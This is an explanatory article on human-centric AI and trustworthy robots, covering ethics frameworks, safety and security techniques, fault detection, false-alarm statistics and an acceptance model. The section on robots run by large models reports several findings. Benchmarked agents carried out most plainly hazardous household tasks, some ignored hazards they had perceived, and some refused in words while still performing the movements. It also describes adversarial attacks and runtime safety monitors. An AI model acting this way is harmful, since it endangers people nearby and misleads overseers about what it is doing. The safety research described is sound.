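# Human-centric AI as a design principle for trustworthy robots and autonomous systems

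## What do "human-centric AI" and "trustworthy robot" mean?

Human-centric AI is AI designed to serve and strengthen people and to stay under human control. Japan's government and a European Union expert group both based sets of principles on the idea in 2019. Engineers have since applied it to robots and autonomous systems, such as robot arms, driverless cars and drones, which sense, decide and act in the physical world with some independence. In *The Challenges and Opportunities of Human-Centred AI for Trustworthy Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2022), He, Gray, Cangelosi and three co-authors sorted the ethical concerns about such machines into three phases (immediate, near- and medium-term, and longer-term). They wrote that all three "require human-centric AI for the development of a trustworthy RAS" (robots and autonomous systems).

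That is a lot for one sentence to carry. It covers everything from the camera on a household robot to machines more capable than any person. Whether it holds depends on what its terms mean, and researchers and governments use most of them in more than one way. (The spelling, at least, makes no difference: He and colleagues have "human-centred" in their title and "human-centric" in the sentence about the phases, for the same thing.)

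### Where the three phases come from

The phases come from one sentence in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bird, Fox-Skelly et al., 2020), a study drafted at the University of the West of England for the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). In defining AI ethics, Bird and colleagues wrote that it spans immediate concerns such as data privacy and bias in current systems, near- and medium-term concerns such as jobs and the workplace, and longer-term concerns about AI that reaches or exceeds human-equivalent capabilities.

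The sentence describes the breadth of the field, not a development plan. It does not use the word "phase" or imply that engineers must settle one group of concerns before starting the next, or that one design principle addresses them all. Bird and colleagues organized their survey by kind of impact, covering society, human psychology, the financial system, law, the environment and trust. The timeline came from He and colleagues, who placed the three groups on it and then added detail to each.

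| Phase | Examples from Bird and colleagues | What He and colleagues put there |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Data privacy and bias in current AI systems | Bias in people and in learning algorithms; deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users; opaque decisions; the need for regulation that the public accepts |
| Near- and medium-term | Effects of AI and robots on jobs and the workplace | Robots taking over human jobs; finding more advanced roles for people; the rights of robots |
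| Longer-term | AI that reaches or exceeds human-equivalent capabilities | Governing innovation so as to avoid superintelligence and a "singularity", meaning technological growth that nobody can control or reverse |

Concerns about robots already in use belong to the immediate phase, not the near-term one. "Near-term" and "medium-term" share a single phase, which covers the place of robots in society, above all in work and law. These labels date from March 2020, more than six years ago, so some concerns that were near-term then may be current now.

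He and colleagues took most of what they put under these headings from other people's lists. A 2019 white paper from the UK-RAS Network, a British robotics research network, had named seven issues: bias, deception, employment, opacity, safety, oversight and privacy. He and colleagues set safety and privacy aside because they deal with both elsewhere in the article. As a result, privacy, the first example in the STOA study, is oddly missing from their own four immediate challenges.

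He and colleagues want transparent decision-making in robots "to enable control and avoid oversight", a phrase that is easy to misread. "Oversight" here presumably means something that people have overlooked, since the May 2021 preprint, He, Gray and Cangelosi (2021), has "for scrutiny and avoiding oversight". He and colleagues do repeatedly ask for human oversight in the usual sense, the ability of a responsible person to understand, correct, interrupt or stop a system.

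### Robots, trust and trustworthiness

A robot vacuum cleaner works in a "sense, decide and act" loop. Its sensors detect a chair leg, its software marks the leg on a map of the room and computes a path around it, and its motors turn the wheels. Once the robot has moved, its sensors take new readings and the loop starts again. A person can also intervene in the loop, for instance by marking off part of the room or pressing stop. He et al. take the loop from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and add human-machine interaction.

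They mention the vacuum cleaner because its failures are much less likely to be catastrophic than those of a car or an aircraft. A driverless car runs the same kind of loop at speed among pedestrians, and a wrong reading at the start of the loop can cause a wrong movement at the end. The loop need not involve learning, and Bird and colleagues point out that many highly capable robots use no machine learning. Bird and colleagues treat robots with AI on board as a subset of AI that operates in a street, a hospital or a home, and they trace almost all the ethical issues in their survey to interaction with people. He and colleagues take a broader view and also count automated trading systems and self-managing telecommunication networks, which have no body, though their argument relies mostly on machines that have one.

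Trust is a person's willingness to rely on such a machine. The machine is trustworthy if evidence about how it behaves justifies that reliance. People can trust a machine too little or too much. A nervous passenger may refuse to ride in a car with an excellent safety record, and a confident driver may stop watching the road in a car that still needs watching. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives Tesla's "Autopilot" as an example of misplaced confidence, because the name suggests more capability than the system has, which can make drivers less vigilant.

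Designers can misplace their trust too. According to Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, the engineers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that an automated flight-control function could not fail. They left it out of the user manual, and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual override. The two crashes that followed killed 346 people. Shneiderman prefers the word "trustworthy" to "trusted" because some systems that people trust may not deserve it. His remedy is independent oversight by regulators, standards bodies, auditors and insurers from outside the company that built the system.

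He and colleagues mostly keep to the same distinction. They write that trust can speed up the adoption of robots, but "only if trust is not misplaced", and they define a trustworthy robot by five properties: safety, security, system health, human-machine interaction, and compliance with law and ethics. But their description of the interaction property calls for a robot that is "trusted and easy to use", which makes people's trust in the robot part of what is supposed to justify that trust. A maker could then make its robot count as more trustworthy by improving its advertising, which is presumably not what they intended.

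Trustworthiness is also relative to a use. Evidence that would satisfy anyone about a vacuum cleaner would say very little about a surgical robot.

### Who stands at the centre

"Human-centric" is harder to define than "trustworthy". Staff at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre noted that research and policy documents do not always share a vocabulary, which often leads to misunderstandings. They then compiled a glossary of 230 AI terms, with a focus on the human-centric approach. Three uses of the word matter for robots.

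One definition comes from European policy. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets seven requirements for it. People must keep their agency and be able to oversee the system. The system must be safe and technically sound, protect personal data, be open about how it works, treat people fairly whatever their background, and benefit society and the environment. Somebody must also be answerable for what it does.

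For agency and oversight, the group wanted AI systems to help people make informed decisions and to foster their fundamental rights. It also wanted a person to be able to approve individual decisions, monitor the system, or decide whether to use it at all. Malwina Anna Wójcik, writing on algorithms and social exclusion, traces the human-centric approach to the group's appeal to human dignity, by which each person has "a unique and inalienable moral status". Dignity is also a cornerstone of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The "human" in human-centric AI is therefore a person with rights, whether or not they chose to deal with the machine.

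Japan had settled its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* ten days earlier, on 29 March 2019, going by the dates in a *Comparison of AI guidelines* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The principles are based on the values of dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. They apply to "highly complex information systems in general", a category broad enough to include most modern robots. The Japanese position on dignity is close to the European one. According to the Japanese-language text from Japan's Cabinet Office, society should not pursue efficiency until people depend too heavily on AI, or use AI to control how people behave. The text says people should master AI as a tool, and so become more creative and find more rewarding work.

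The principles differ in purpose. In the Japanese texts, "human-centric" refers to society as much as to the individual. The Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI started its draft from the United Nations development goals and the shared problems of the environment and inequality, then turned to Japan's own falling birth rate, ageing population, labour shortages and rising public spending. The Cabinet Office text describes AI as a public good for humankind.

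The remaining use of the term is found in human-computer interaction, the study of how people work with machines. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, compares the present with the 1980s, when designers built computers mainly for experts and a movement for human-centred design arose in response. Researchers began extending that approach to AI in about 2018. Under Xu's definition, AI should serve, augment and empower people rather than harm or replace them. Xu's 2019 framework requires designers to consider technology, human factors and ethics together. Shneiderman emphasises performance and control. He wants to combine high automation with high human control, as in a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer incisions. In this tradition, the human at the centre is typically the user.

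Advocates of human-centric AI disagree about whether an AI system can be a collaborator, which matters for robots. Shneiderman denies that computers are teammates or collaborators. Xu accepts that an AI system can be both a tool and a collaborator, provided that people keep the leading role and the final authority.

All of these writers and institutions want AI to improve human lives and want people to stay in charge of it. Their lists also overlap, since the European guidelines include the well-being of society and Xu includes fairness and privacy. Their emphases differ, though, and this can matter a great deal in a particular case. Suppose a nursing home buys a robot that lifts residents out of bed and films them so that it can do so safely. The carers find it easy to direct and stop, so its interaction design is good. It also relieves a labour shortage, which counts in its favour under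 the Japanese principles. But a resident who never agreed to be filmed has a complaint under the European guidelines, however satisfied the carers are. Calling the robot "human-centric" is therefore not very informative unless we specify which people we mean.

### From a list of concerns to a requirement

He and colleagues are closest in their views to the interaction researchers. They describe human-centred AI as "a means of improving the relationship between humans and RAS", and they draw on Lex Fridman's seven principles for human-centred cars, the first of which is shared autonomy between the car and the human. However, the concerns in their three phases come largely from ethics and policy, and many involve people who have no relationship with the robot, such as a worker it replaces.

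This makes the word "require" hard to interpret. If human-centric AI means AI that does people no wrong, then every ethical concern requires it by definition, and an engineer learns nothing from the claim. If it means AI that the user can steer and stop, the claim is informative, but such control seems insufficient to address every concern. For example, a warehouse manager may have full control over the robots that replace the staff, and a stop button does not reveal bias in the training data. The more defensible reading is that each phase needs AI that serves people, strengthens them and stays under their control, though this may not be enough. Even this reading needs an argument for each phase, because a robot can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

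He and colleagues do not make that argument. They refer the reader to their later section on human-centred AI, which covers public acceptance, human-level machine intelligence, the augmentation of human abilities and the impact of AI on people, but does not go back through the phases one by one. Applying the principle to each phase is therefore a reconstruction. The preprint's wording, that the concerns "are calling for" human-centered AI, fits what they wrote better than "require" does.

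The section contains usable material. He and colleagues ask for technology that is demonstrably fair, safe and open to investigation after errors, which is relevant to the immediate phase. They also call for a redesign of work, a near- and medium-term matter, because of a forecast that six South-East Asian economies could lose 6.6 million jobs to new technologies by 2028. For the longer term, they insist that a human must be able to interrupt a robot at any point. But they treat human-level machine intelligence as a goal after listing superintelligence among the things to avoid. They do not explain how developers would reach human-level intelligence without going on to superintelligence.

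## What must a robot be able to do to count as trustworthy?

He and colleagues define a trustworthy robot by five properties, each of which has practical requirements. The table applies these properties to a robot that delivers medicines around a hospital.

| Property | What the robot must do | How the delivery robot could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Detect hazards in changing surroundings and respond in time, without harming people, property or itself | It does not register a glass door |
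| Security | Protect its communication links, software, hardware and stored personal data | An outsider sends it commands over the wireless network |
| System health | Detect, tolerate and warn of faults in its own parts | A worn bearing slows one wheel and the robot drifts sideways |
| Human-machine interaction | Communicate clearly and let people intervene | Its screen shows a clear path when there is none |
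| Law and ethics | Follow the rules and avoid ethical harm | It keeps video of patients without permission |

He and colleagues word some of these demands as absolutes, asking for robots that are secure against "all cyber threats" and tolerant of "all user mishandling". No machine can meet that standard, and they concede that a robot may not survive every unexpected event it meets for the first time. It makes more sense to treat the five properties as questions that a maker must answer well for a given robot in a given place.

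None of the five requires the robot to be useful. A delivery robot that never leaves its charger is useless, but it won't hit anyone. He and colleagues treat performance separately, while *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by researchers in mainland China and Hong Kong, includes it in the definition. Its standard is "sustained safe success", meaning that the robot reliably completes its tasks while the risks stay acceptable. A robot fails this standard if it refuses every task or if its high average success rate hides a few severe accidents.

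### How one failure crosses the properties

Suppose the delivery robot is moving down a corridor at 1.5 metres per second with its forward distance sensor stuck at 4 metres. A nurse steps out of a doorway 1.5 metres ahead. The planning software registers 4 metres of clear floor and keeps the robot at the same speed. The motor controller carries out the plan exactly, and the robot reaches the nurse one second later.

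Although only the sensor malfunctioned, it is hard to say which property failed. The problem began with system health if heat damaged the sensor, or with security if an intruder altered the reading on its way to the planner. Either way, the result was a safety failure. Interaction also failed, because the robot's screen used the same reading and so did not warn the nurse. If the robot kept no record of its readings, the hospital may never establish who is accountable.

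In robots that interpret scenes and instructions, errors can pass through more stages. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trace how a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action. They also argue that every added capability brings new ways to fail. A face-recognition lock can only make perception errors, whereas a humanoid robot can also reason badly about what it perceives and physically act on its conclusions.

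*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives three reasons why good components are not enough to make a robot trustworthy. First, instructions leave out physical details. For example, "put the pan away" does not specify how heavy or hot the pan is. Second, the same command can have different consequences in different states. A push that closes an empty drawer will injure someone whose hand is in it. Third, components that work well alone can be built on incompatible assumptions, as when a planner is designed for twenty sensor readings a second but the sensor supplies two.

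A backup sensor helps a robot cope with sensor failure only if it is independent of the main sensor. If the two share a power supply, a calibration procedure or a piece of software, one fault can disable both.

Humanoids also have weaknesses that conventional security models for physical machines do not fully cover, according to *SoK*, a review of humanoid cybersecurity by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025). These weaknesses arise because the robots typically run on ordinary networked software, such as the Linux operating system, and receive updates over the air. Surve and her co-authors criticise earlier studies for examining one threat at a time, which misses how an attack on one component can spread to the rest. He et al. give an example from cars, in which a flood of junk messages could make the control system malfunction and leave the throttle stuck.

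### Techniques for safety

To keep a robot from hurting anyone, He and colleagues rely mainly on obstacle detection, anomaly detection and reinforcement learning.

Obstacle detection starts with sensors such as cameras, radar, ultrasound and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A learned classifier then sorts the measurements into things the robot must avoid and things it can ignore. In a system for driverless cars that He and colleagues cite, the classifier picks out moving obstacles by how lidar measurements change over space and time.

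A classifier can recognise only the kinds of thing it was trained on. Anomaly detection is meant to deal with the rest by learning what normal operation looks like and flagging departures from it. A car that has no category for a mattress on the motorway can then still register that the road ahead is unusual. Detection does not tell the car how to respond, and He and colleagues want cars to record such events and learn from them, though they acknowledge that nobody had an effective way for robots to keep learning efficiently while in use.

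Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The program takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to collect more reward over time. Choosing the rewards is difficult. If a delivery adds 10 points and a collision subtracts 100, a policy that makes eleven deliveries and hits one person still has a net score of 10 points.

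A newer method handles safety separately from reward. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe a system called SafeVLA, which trains a robot's policy to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the safety cost at that step, γ is a discount that gives later steps less weight, and E is the average over many runs. Training must keep the average cost within the limit d, so no number of deliveries can make up for an extra collision. But because the limit applies to an average, a policy can stay within it and still cause a rare, severe accident.

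He and colleagues chose techniques that were already central to the field. *Human-Centered AI and Autonomy in Robotics* (Casini, Ducange and colleagues, 2025) mapped 2,564 papers on AI in autonomous robots from 2000 to 2024. Its deep learning cluster had more than 800 papers, mainly on detecting objects, obstacles and people, and its reinforcement learning cluster had more than 500, on navigation and task management. The search terms included "machine learning" and "neural network", which made this result more likely. Paper counts also show what researchers worked on, not whether robots became safer.

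*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review by researchers at the University of Szeged, describes three layers of protection for humanoids. The outermost layer is collision avoidance. If contact happens anyway, the middle layer reduces injury through soft materials and limits on force. The innermost layer handles emergencies such as falls. The review includes a collision detector that distinguishes accidental from intended contact in under 20 milliseconds, with 99.6% accuracy. It also includes an algorithm that predicts a humanoid's loss of balance more than a second in advance, which may be enough time to prevent the fall, or at least to choose a less damaging way to land.

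### Techniques for security

Someone who breaks into a robot may be able to steer it, not just steal data as they could from an office computer. The remote hijacking of a Jeep demonstrated this in 2015. He et al. want robots to defend themselves automatically, because people are often too slow to respond while a robot is operating.

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and the behaviour of programs, and raises an alarm when the pattern looks like an attack. He and colleagues recommend using machine learning for this because the system must process far more data than a person could and adapt as attackers change their methods. They recommend that it start by monitoring the network passively. Such software is difficult to run on robots because their small onboard computers have little spare capacity, and the time it uses is taken from steering.

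Intrusion detection does not help much if the attacker never enters the system. Someone who covers a stop sign with a misleading image has changed what the car's camera sees without touching its code. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example when small, deliberate changes to it cause a learned model to make a mistake. He and colleagues list four kinds of defence:

- Adversarial training adds manipulated examples to the training data, so that the model learns to classify them correctly.
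- Randomisation alters inputs at random, which can spoil a manipulation that depends on precise details.
- Denoising removes the manipulation from the input, or corrects its effects inside the model.
- Provable defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but only against well-defined types of attack.

A guarantee is the most attractive of these, and the hardest to obtain for a robot. Li, Yin and colleagues report that researchers have obtained such guarantees for image classifiers and language models, but that extending the methods to robots run by large models is an open problem. A robot makes a series of decisions using several kinds of input, and each action changes what its camera sees next. A guarantee about one image therefore provides little assurance about the whole journey.

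Robots receive software updates over the network, and an attacker who tampered with an update could switch off collision avoidance. The Szeged review recommends that makers encrypt updates and sign them cryptographically, and that the robot check its software every time it starts. The review also ranks security measures by how directly they prevent physical harm, so measures that keep the robot's software intact and available generally rank above those that keep data confidential, such as fingerprint login.

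### Finding a fault: a worked example

Engineers have good methods for predicting how a machine might fail. He et al. point out that these methods are almost impossible to use while the machine is running, so the robot also has to diagnose itself. Self-diagnosis involves three tasks. Fault detection establishes that something is wrong and when it started, fault isolation locates the faulty part, and fault identification determines the type of fault and its severity.

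One common way to detect faults is to compare the robot with a model of a healthy robot. The model takes the same commands and predicts what the sensors should read. If the actual readings differ from the predictions by more than a set threshold, the system reports a fault.

Suppose the delivery robot sends its left motor a command, and the model predicts a wheel speed of 0.98 metres per second, but the wheel's speed sensor reads 0.60. The difference of 0.38 is well above a threshold of 0.10, so the robot has detected a fault.

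The robot cannot isolate the fault from this one reading. The wheel may really be turning at 0.60 because a bearing has seized or the motor is failing, or it may be turning at 0.98 as commanded while the sensor under-reports. Both faults produce the same reading, so the robot needs a second sensor on the same wheel to tell them apart.

| Second sensor reads | Most likely explanation | Sensible response |
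|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | The first sensor is faulty and the wheel is fine | Ignore the first sensor, finish the trip slowly and request a repair |
| 0.61 | The wheel really is slow | Stop relying on that wheel and call for help |
| 0.80 | Unclear, since the second sensor agrees with neither the model nor the first sensor | Treat both the speed and the cause as unknown |

Confusing the first two cases can be dangerous. If the wheel is fine but the robot relies on a faulty sensor that wrongly shows it running slow, it will send the motor more power and speed up or swerve. If the wheel really is slow but the robot treats the reading as a sensor fault, it will keep driving on a failing wheel.

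Even in the second row, the cause of the slow wheel is uncertain. The wheel may be broken, or the robot may be climbing a ramp with a heavy load that the model did not allow for, in which case the model needs correcting. The comparison also depends on the two sensors being independent. If both take their power from the same failing circuit, their readings may match and both be wrong.

Identifying the type of fault takes more readings. He and colleagues mention work by Hashimoto and colleagues that distinguished three types of failure in a mobile robot's internal sensors: hard, noise and scale. Suppose our robot has traced a fault to its first sensor and now slows until the wheel turns at 0.50. A frozen sensor will still read 0.60. A sensor with a scale failure that reports about 61% of the true speed will read about 0.31. A sensor with a noise failure will give readings that jump about.

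The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. At 0.02 the robot would report a fault whenever a wheel crossed a doormat, and at 0.50 it would have missed the fault in this example. Other methods do not need an explicit model of the whole robot. They may detect changes in a joint's vibration, or use experts' knowledge of which symptoms go with which causes. He and colleagues think a combination of methods may be the most accurate, but that finding the cause quickly remains difficult in a machine with many interconnected parts.

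The computer that runs the diagnosis can also fail. In an experiment described in the Szeged review, Bodmann and colleagues ran control policies trained by reinforcement learning on a small AI chip and exposed it to a neutron beam to simulate years of natural cosmic radiation. The chip's error rate was up to 18 times what international reliability standards allow, and the errors included wrong velocities and positions.

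### Why most alarms can be false

Fault, intrusion and anomaly detectors share a statistical problem. He et al. warn briefly that engineers who try to catch more anomalies cannot ignore false positives. The warning deserves more discussion because the numbers are surprising.

Take a detector that catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags only 1% of normal readings. Suppose one reading in 10,000 is faulty. Out of a million readings, 100 are faulty and 999,900 are normal. The detector catches 99 of the faults, but it also flags 9,999 of the normal readings. The share of its alarms that are correct is

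99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.0098, or about 1%.

At ten readings a second, a million readings take about 28 hours, and the robot would raise a false alarm roughly every ten seconds. Most alarms would be false even though the detector is reasonably accurate, because faults are so rare that 1% of the normal readings greatly outnumber them.

We therefore can't infer much about how often a detector's alarms are correct from its accuracy alone, such as the 99.6% for the collision detector above. Our detector is right about 99% of all readings, but a broken detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of them. To judge a detector, we need to know how many faults it catches, how often it flags normal readings, and how common faults are where the robot works. Almost any detector will look better on a test set of half faults and half normal readings than it will in use.

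One remedy is for the robot to raise an alarm only after three flagged readings in a row. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on three normal readings is one in a million, compared with one in a hundred on a single reading. The detector still catches a lasting fault on its first three readings about 97% of the time, and about 99% of alarms are now correct. Waiting delays the alarm by two readings, or 0.2 seconds, in which our delivery robot travels 30 centimetres. However, the errors may well not be independent, since low sun can dazzle a camera for minutes and produce hundreds of false flags in a row.

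An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. *Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) draws on the smoke detector principle from evolutionary biology, which holds that a defensive system may do well to favour false alarms if missing a real threat does far more harm than responding unnecessarily. Our original detector raises 101 false alarms for every fault it catches, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about 101 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible if the robot responds by slowing down a little, but less so if it makes an emergency stop, which can be dangerous when the robot is balancing or carrying a load.

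### Robots run by large models

He et al. wrote about robots with separate programs for perceiving, planning and moving. Many developers now replace much of this software with a single vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movements. Li, Yin et al. describe such models as increasingly dominant in general-purpose robots.

The models have three main parts. A visual encoder converts the images into a form that a language model can process, the language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into motor commands. Developers first train the model on images and text from the internet, then on recordings of robots performing tasks, usually under human control. One widely used collection has about a million such demonstrations from 22 types of robot. In the second stage, the model typically learns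 to imitate the demonstrator. The standard training objective rewards a close match and has no separate term for danger.

These robots can follow instructions that nobody programmed, but they can also be brittle. Li, Yin and colleagues argue that models' scores of above 90% on a popular benchmark are often misleading, because the test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes. When the VLATest project varied the objects, lighting, camera angles and wording of instructions, seven models averaged success rates of 12.4%, 6.0%, 1.2% and 0.5% on four tasks of increasing difficulty.

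A robot that competently carries out a harmful task is a greater worry than one that fails at its task, which may do no harm. Li, Yin and colleagues report on SafeAgentBench, which gave simulated household agents 750 tasks. The most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of the plainly hazardous ones. In another benchmark, AgentSafe, many agents correctly perceived a hazard but ignored it when planning. Models can also refuse an instruction in words while producing the movements that carry it out. VLATest and SafeAgentBench date from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

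More recent work suggests that the gap between understanding and acting has not closed. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks that require the same movements and differ only in whether the result is dangerous. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The pairing solves a problem with earlier tests, in which a clumsy robot could look safe because it could not complete the dangerous task.

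Chen and colleagues trained four models on only the safe versions of the tasks, then tested them on both the safe and dangerous versions. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On one pair of pouring tasks, in which the dangerous version involved electronics, a model called π0 went from 0% to 24% success on the safe version and from 0% to 18% on the dangerous one. The researchers saw the same pattern when they ran π0 on a real robot arm.

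Capable robots need not be dangerous. Chen and colleagues deliberately left safety out of the training, but a manufacturer could include it. Their experiment shows, however, that a robot does not become cautious just by becoming skilful, even when it contains a language model whose training text presumably included a lot about power sockets.

In October 2026, Vo and Phung examined the internal activity of three of the models while showing them about 1,500 videos of household robots causing harm, such as starting a kitchen fire. They gave the same instruction each time, "complete the household task." The models' internal activity changed most sharply when the harm became visible, mainly in the parts that process images and language and less in the parts that generate actions. In most of the settings tested, the models' first movement was predominantly towards the danger.

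This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it sounds. When Vo and Phung controlled for movement and other visual changes in the videos, the internal response near the moment of harm shrank to about a third of its size, so much of it may have been a response to movement on the screen. They also did not compare the first movements with those in calm scenes, so the arm may have been reaching for the object that the task seemed to involve, as it would have done anyway. Retreat is also not always right, since a robot has to move towards a falling mug to catch it.

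### Safeguards for these robots

Developers can intervene in training, for instance by using a safety budget like SafeVLA's, training the robot on people's corrections of its mistakes, or removing unsafe behaviours afterwards. They can also add safeguards that operate while the robot is working. Li, Yin and colleagues divide these safeguards into a fast loop that runs about 100 times a second and a slow loop that runs about once a second.

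The fast loop filters movements. When the model outputs an action outside mathematically defined safe limits, the filter replaces it with the nearest action within them. For example, if the model outputs a speed of 1.0 metre per second towards a person, and the limit at that distance is 0.3, the filter sends 0.3 to the motors.

Such a filter can be very good at preventing collisions, but it cannot interpret what the robot is doing. A robot can hand a knife to a baby without a collision, so a filter that checks only distances and speeds will allow it. The slow loop is supposed to handle such cases. A second AI model monitors the scene, or a language model translates a rule such as "stay away from the laptop" into a minimum distance that the fast loop enforces.

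A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres between checks if it checks once a second, but only 1.5 centimetres if it checks 100 times a second. A robot that waited for the slow loop before every movement would be safer in some respects, but too slow to catch anything or get out of anyone's way.

Strict safeguards can also restrict a robot unnecessarily and create some of the risk they are meant to prevent. A filter with wide safety margins blocks harmless actions, and Li, Yin and colleagues warn that repeated corrections can push the robot into situations unlike anything in its training, where its model is less reliable.

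Researchers disagree somewhat about lighter alternatives. Li, Yin and colleagues describe the add-on safety layer in *HazardArena* as an efficient compromise that stops dangerous actions without the usual delay. Chen and colleagues are less enthusiastic. Their layer uses an outside AI model to check whether an action is safe, at the start of the task and then about every 20 steps, and they found that it misses whatever that model misses. They also trained the robot on an equal mix of refusal examples and safe tasks, but it relied on superficial cues when the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike. Their caution seems warranted, because safeguards are most needed in these cases.

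Another approach is for the robot to detect when it is likely to fail. Researchers measure this ability by calibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with its actual success rate. If a model reports 90% confidence on 100 grasps and succeeds in 70, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A well-calibrated robot could use the fast loop for routine work and switch to the slow loop, or ask a person for help, when its confidence drops. Other systems try to predict failure from the model's internal activity, or from the paths of the robot and the objects around it, and one produces a warning in under a tenth of a second. With any of these monitors, a robot that rarely fails needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, because otherwise most of the warnings will be false.

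### Where the research effort goes

The five properties depend on one another, but researchers have not given them equal attention. The Szeged review of humanoid safety, published in December 2025, started with 3,973 database records and narrowed them down to 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. Physical safety was the largest category. Ethical and social questions came next, and fewer studies dealt with cybersecurity and software, or with standards and regulation. (The review counts hardware faults under physical safety, so it has no separate figure for system health.)

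The field is growing fast. The review includes 10 studies from 2021 and 50 from 2025, even though its last search was in early October of that year. But the growth is uneven, with fewer people studying update systems than sensors and soft joints. This gap is a problem for physical safety because a humanoid's collision avoidance is software, and anyone who can alter the software can disable it. A weakness in the update system could therefore undermine years of work on sensors and soft joints. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* recommends that engineers treat safety and security as a single design problem.

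The review also cites an earlier survey by Arents and colleagues of research on people and robots working together. More than half of the studies in that survey did not refer to any specific safety standard, and a quarter reported no explicit safety measures during their experiments, though some researchers may have taken precautions they did not report.

The number of papers on a topic is only a rough guide to how neglected it is, because some topics may need more papers than others. The Szeged reviewers also covered only work published in English, did not grade the quality of the studies, and did not have a second person check the data they extracted. Perhaps most importantly, companies do much of the work on humanoid safety and keep a good deal of it private. Manufacturers may know more about the security of their robots than the public literature suggests, but a hospital deciding whether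 to buy one cannot examine unpublished evidence.

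## Do people accept robots because they are trustworthy?

A hospital may buy a robot without seeing good evidence that it is safe, or refuse one with an excellent record. In their acceptance model, He and colleagues link trustworthiness to people's choices. They present the model as a framework for the requirements of human-centric AI. If it is right, engineers who make a robot trustworthy and good at its job can expect people to use it. The evidence only partly supports this. Some people follow robots they have just seen fail, and many are unwilling to ride in self-driving cars that injure people less often than human drivers do.

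### The model, link by link

In this model, accepting a robot means choosing to adopt, follow or use it, and people do so only if the robot has both worthiness and trustiness. Worthiness means being good enough at the task, and it comes from the robot's performance. Trustiness means being reliable and faithful to the user, and it comes from the robot's reliability together with the five properties of a trustworthy robot. For example, a household robot that cleans well but leaks video of the bedroom lacks trustiness, while one that is harmless, secure and discreet but leaves the floor dirty lacks worthiness, and its owner will presumably stop using it.

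He and colleagues define reliability as the likelihood that a system will produce correct results in use. They add that a reliable system does not silently carry on when its behaviour may be wrong. In the model, reliability contributes to trustiness and also affects performance, which in turn affects worthiness.

| From | To | Link | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Worthiness | Direct | The robot must do the job well enough |
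| Reliability | Trustiness | Direct | Users expect a reliable system when they choose one |
| Safety, security, system health and interaction | Reliability | Direct | Problems with any of them can cause errors |
| Safety, security, privacy and interaction | Ethics | Direct | Each of them is an ethical issue |
| Ethics | Trustiness | Direct | It is a key property in its own right |
| Privacy | Trustiness | Direct | Users care about it, though it depends on security |
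| Security | Trustiness | Indirect | An attack does its harm through safety or privacy |
| System health | Trustiness | Indirect | A fault does its harm through the robot's behaviour |

An indirect link passes through something else. Few users care about a worn bearing itself, but they will care if it makes the robot swerve into someone.

The weight of each link may also vary by application. He et al. note that a household robot may have fewer safety requirements than a car. Someone buying a robot vacuum cleaner might reasonably worry more about what its camera records than about how fast it moves.

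### Where the model is unclear

He and colleagues arrived at the model by argument, not by fitting it to data, and they give no figures for the weights. They nevertheless make the strong predictions that people accept a robot only if it has both qualities, and that they would accept a trustworthy autonomous vehicle that meets the model's requirements.

System health is one of the five properties that make up trustiness, but He et al. also conclude that it is only indirectly related to trustiness. Both can be true if health affects trustiness only through safety and reliability. In that case, adding up a robot's scores for health, safety and reliability may count a single fault, such as a worn bearing, three times. Security raises the same problem. Worthiness and trustiness also overlap, because an unreliable robot scores lower on both.

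A bigger problem is that the model leaves out what people believe about the robot. It links the robot's actual properties directly to people's decisions, but hardly any buyers can inspect a robot's software or test its sensors. They have to rely on advertising, reputation, appearance and perhaps a demonstration.

This helps to explain a disagreement about security. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their acceptance model for connected and autonomous vehicles because, according to He and colleagues, people may not be aware of its importance. He and colleagues put it back in because an attack can cause harm. Both choices are defensible, since Zhang's group was describing what people consider and He's group was describing what they ought to consider, but we should not expect one model to do both.

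People may be more aware of security now. In a survey of nine countries reported in TechRadar's *What the UK's robot anxiety reveals about how automation will scale* (2026), 51% of adults worried about robots being hacked or misused, compared with 41% who worried about malfunction or harm. (The article's author is the chief technology officer of Hexagon, a company with a commercial interest in robots.)

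### What a proper test would need

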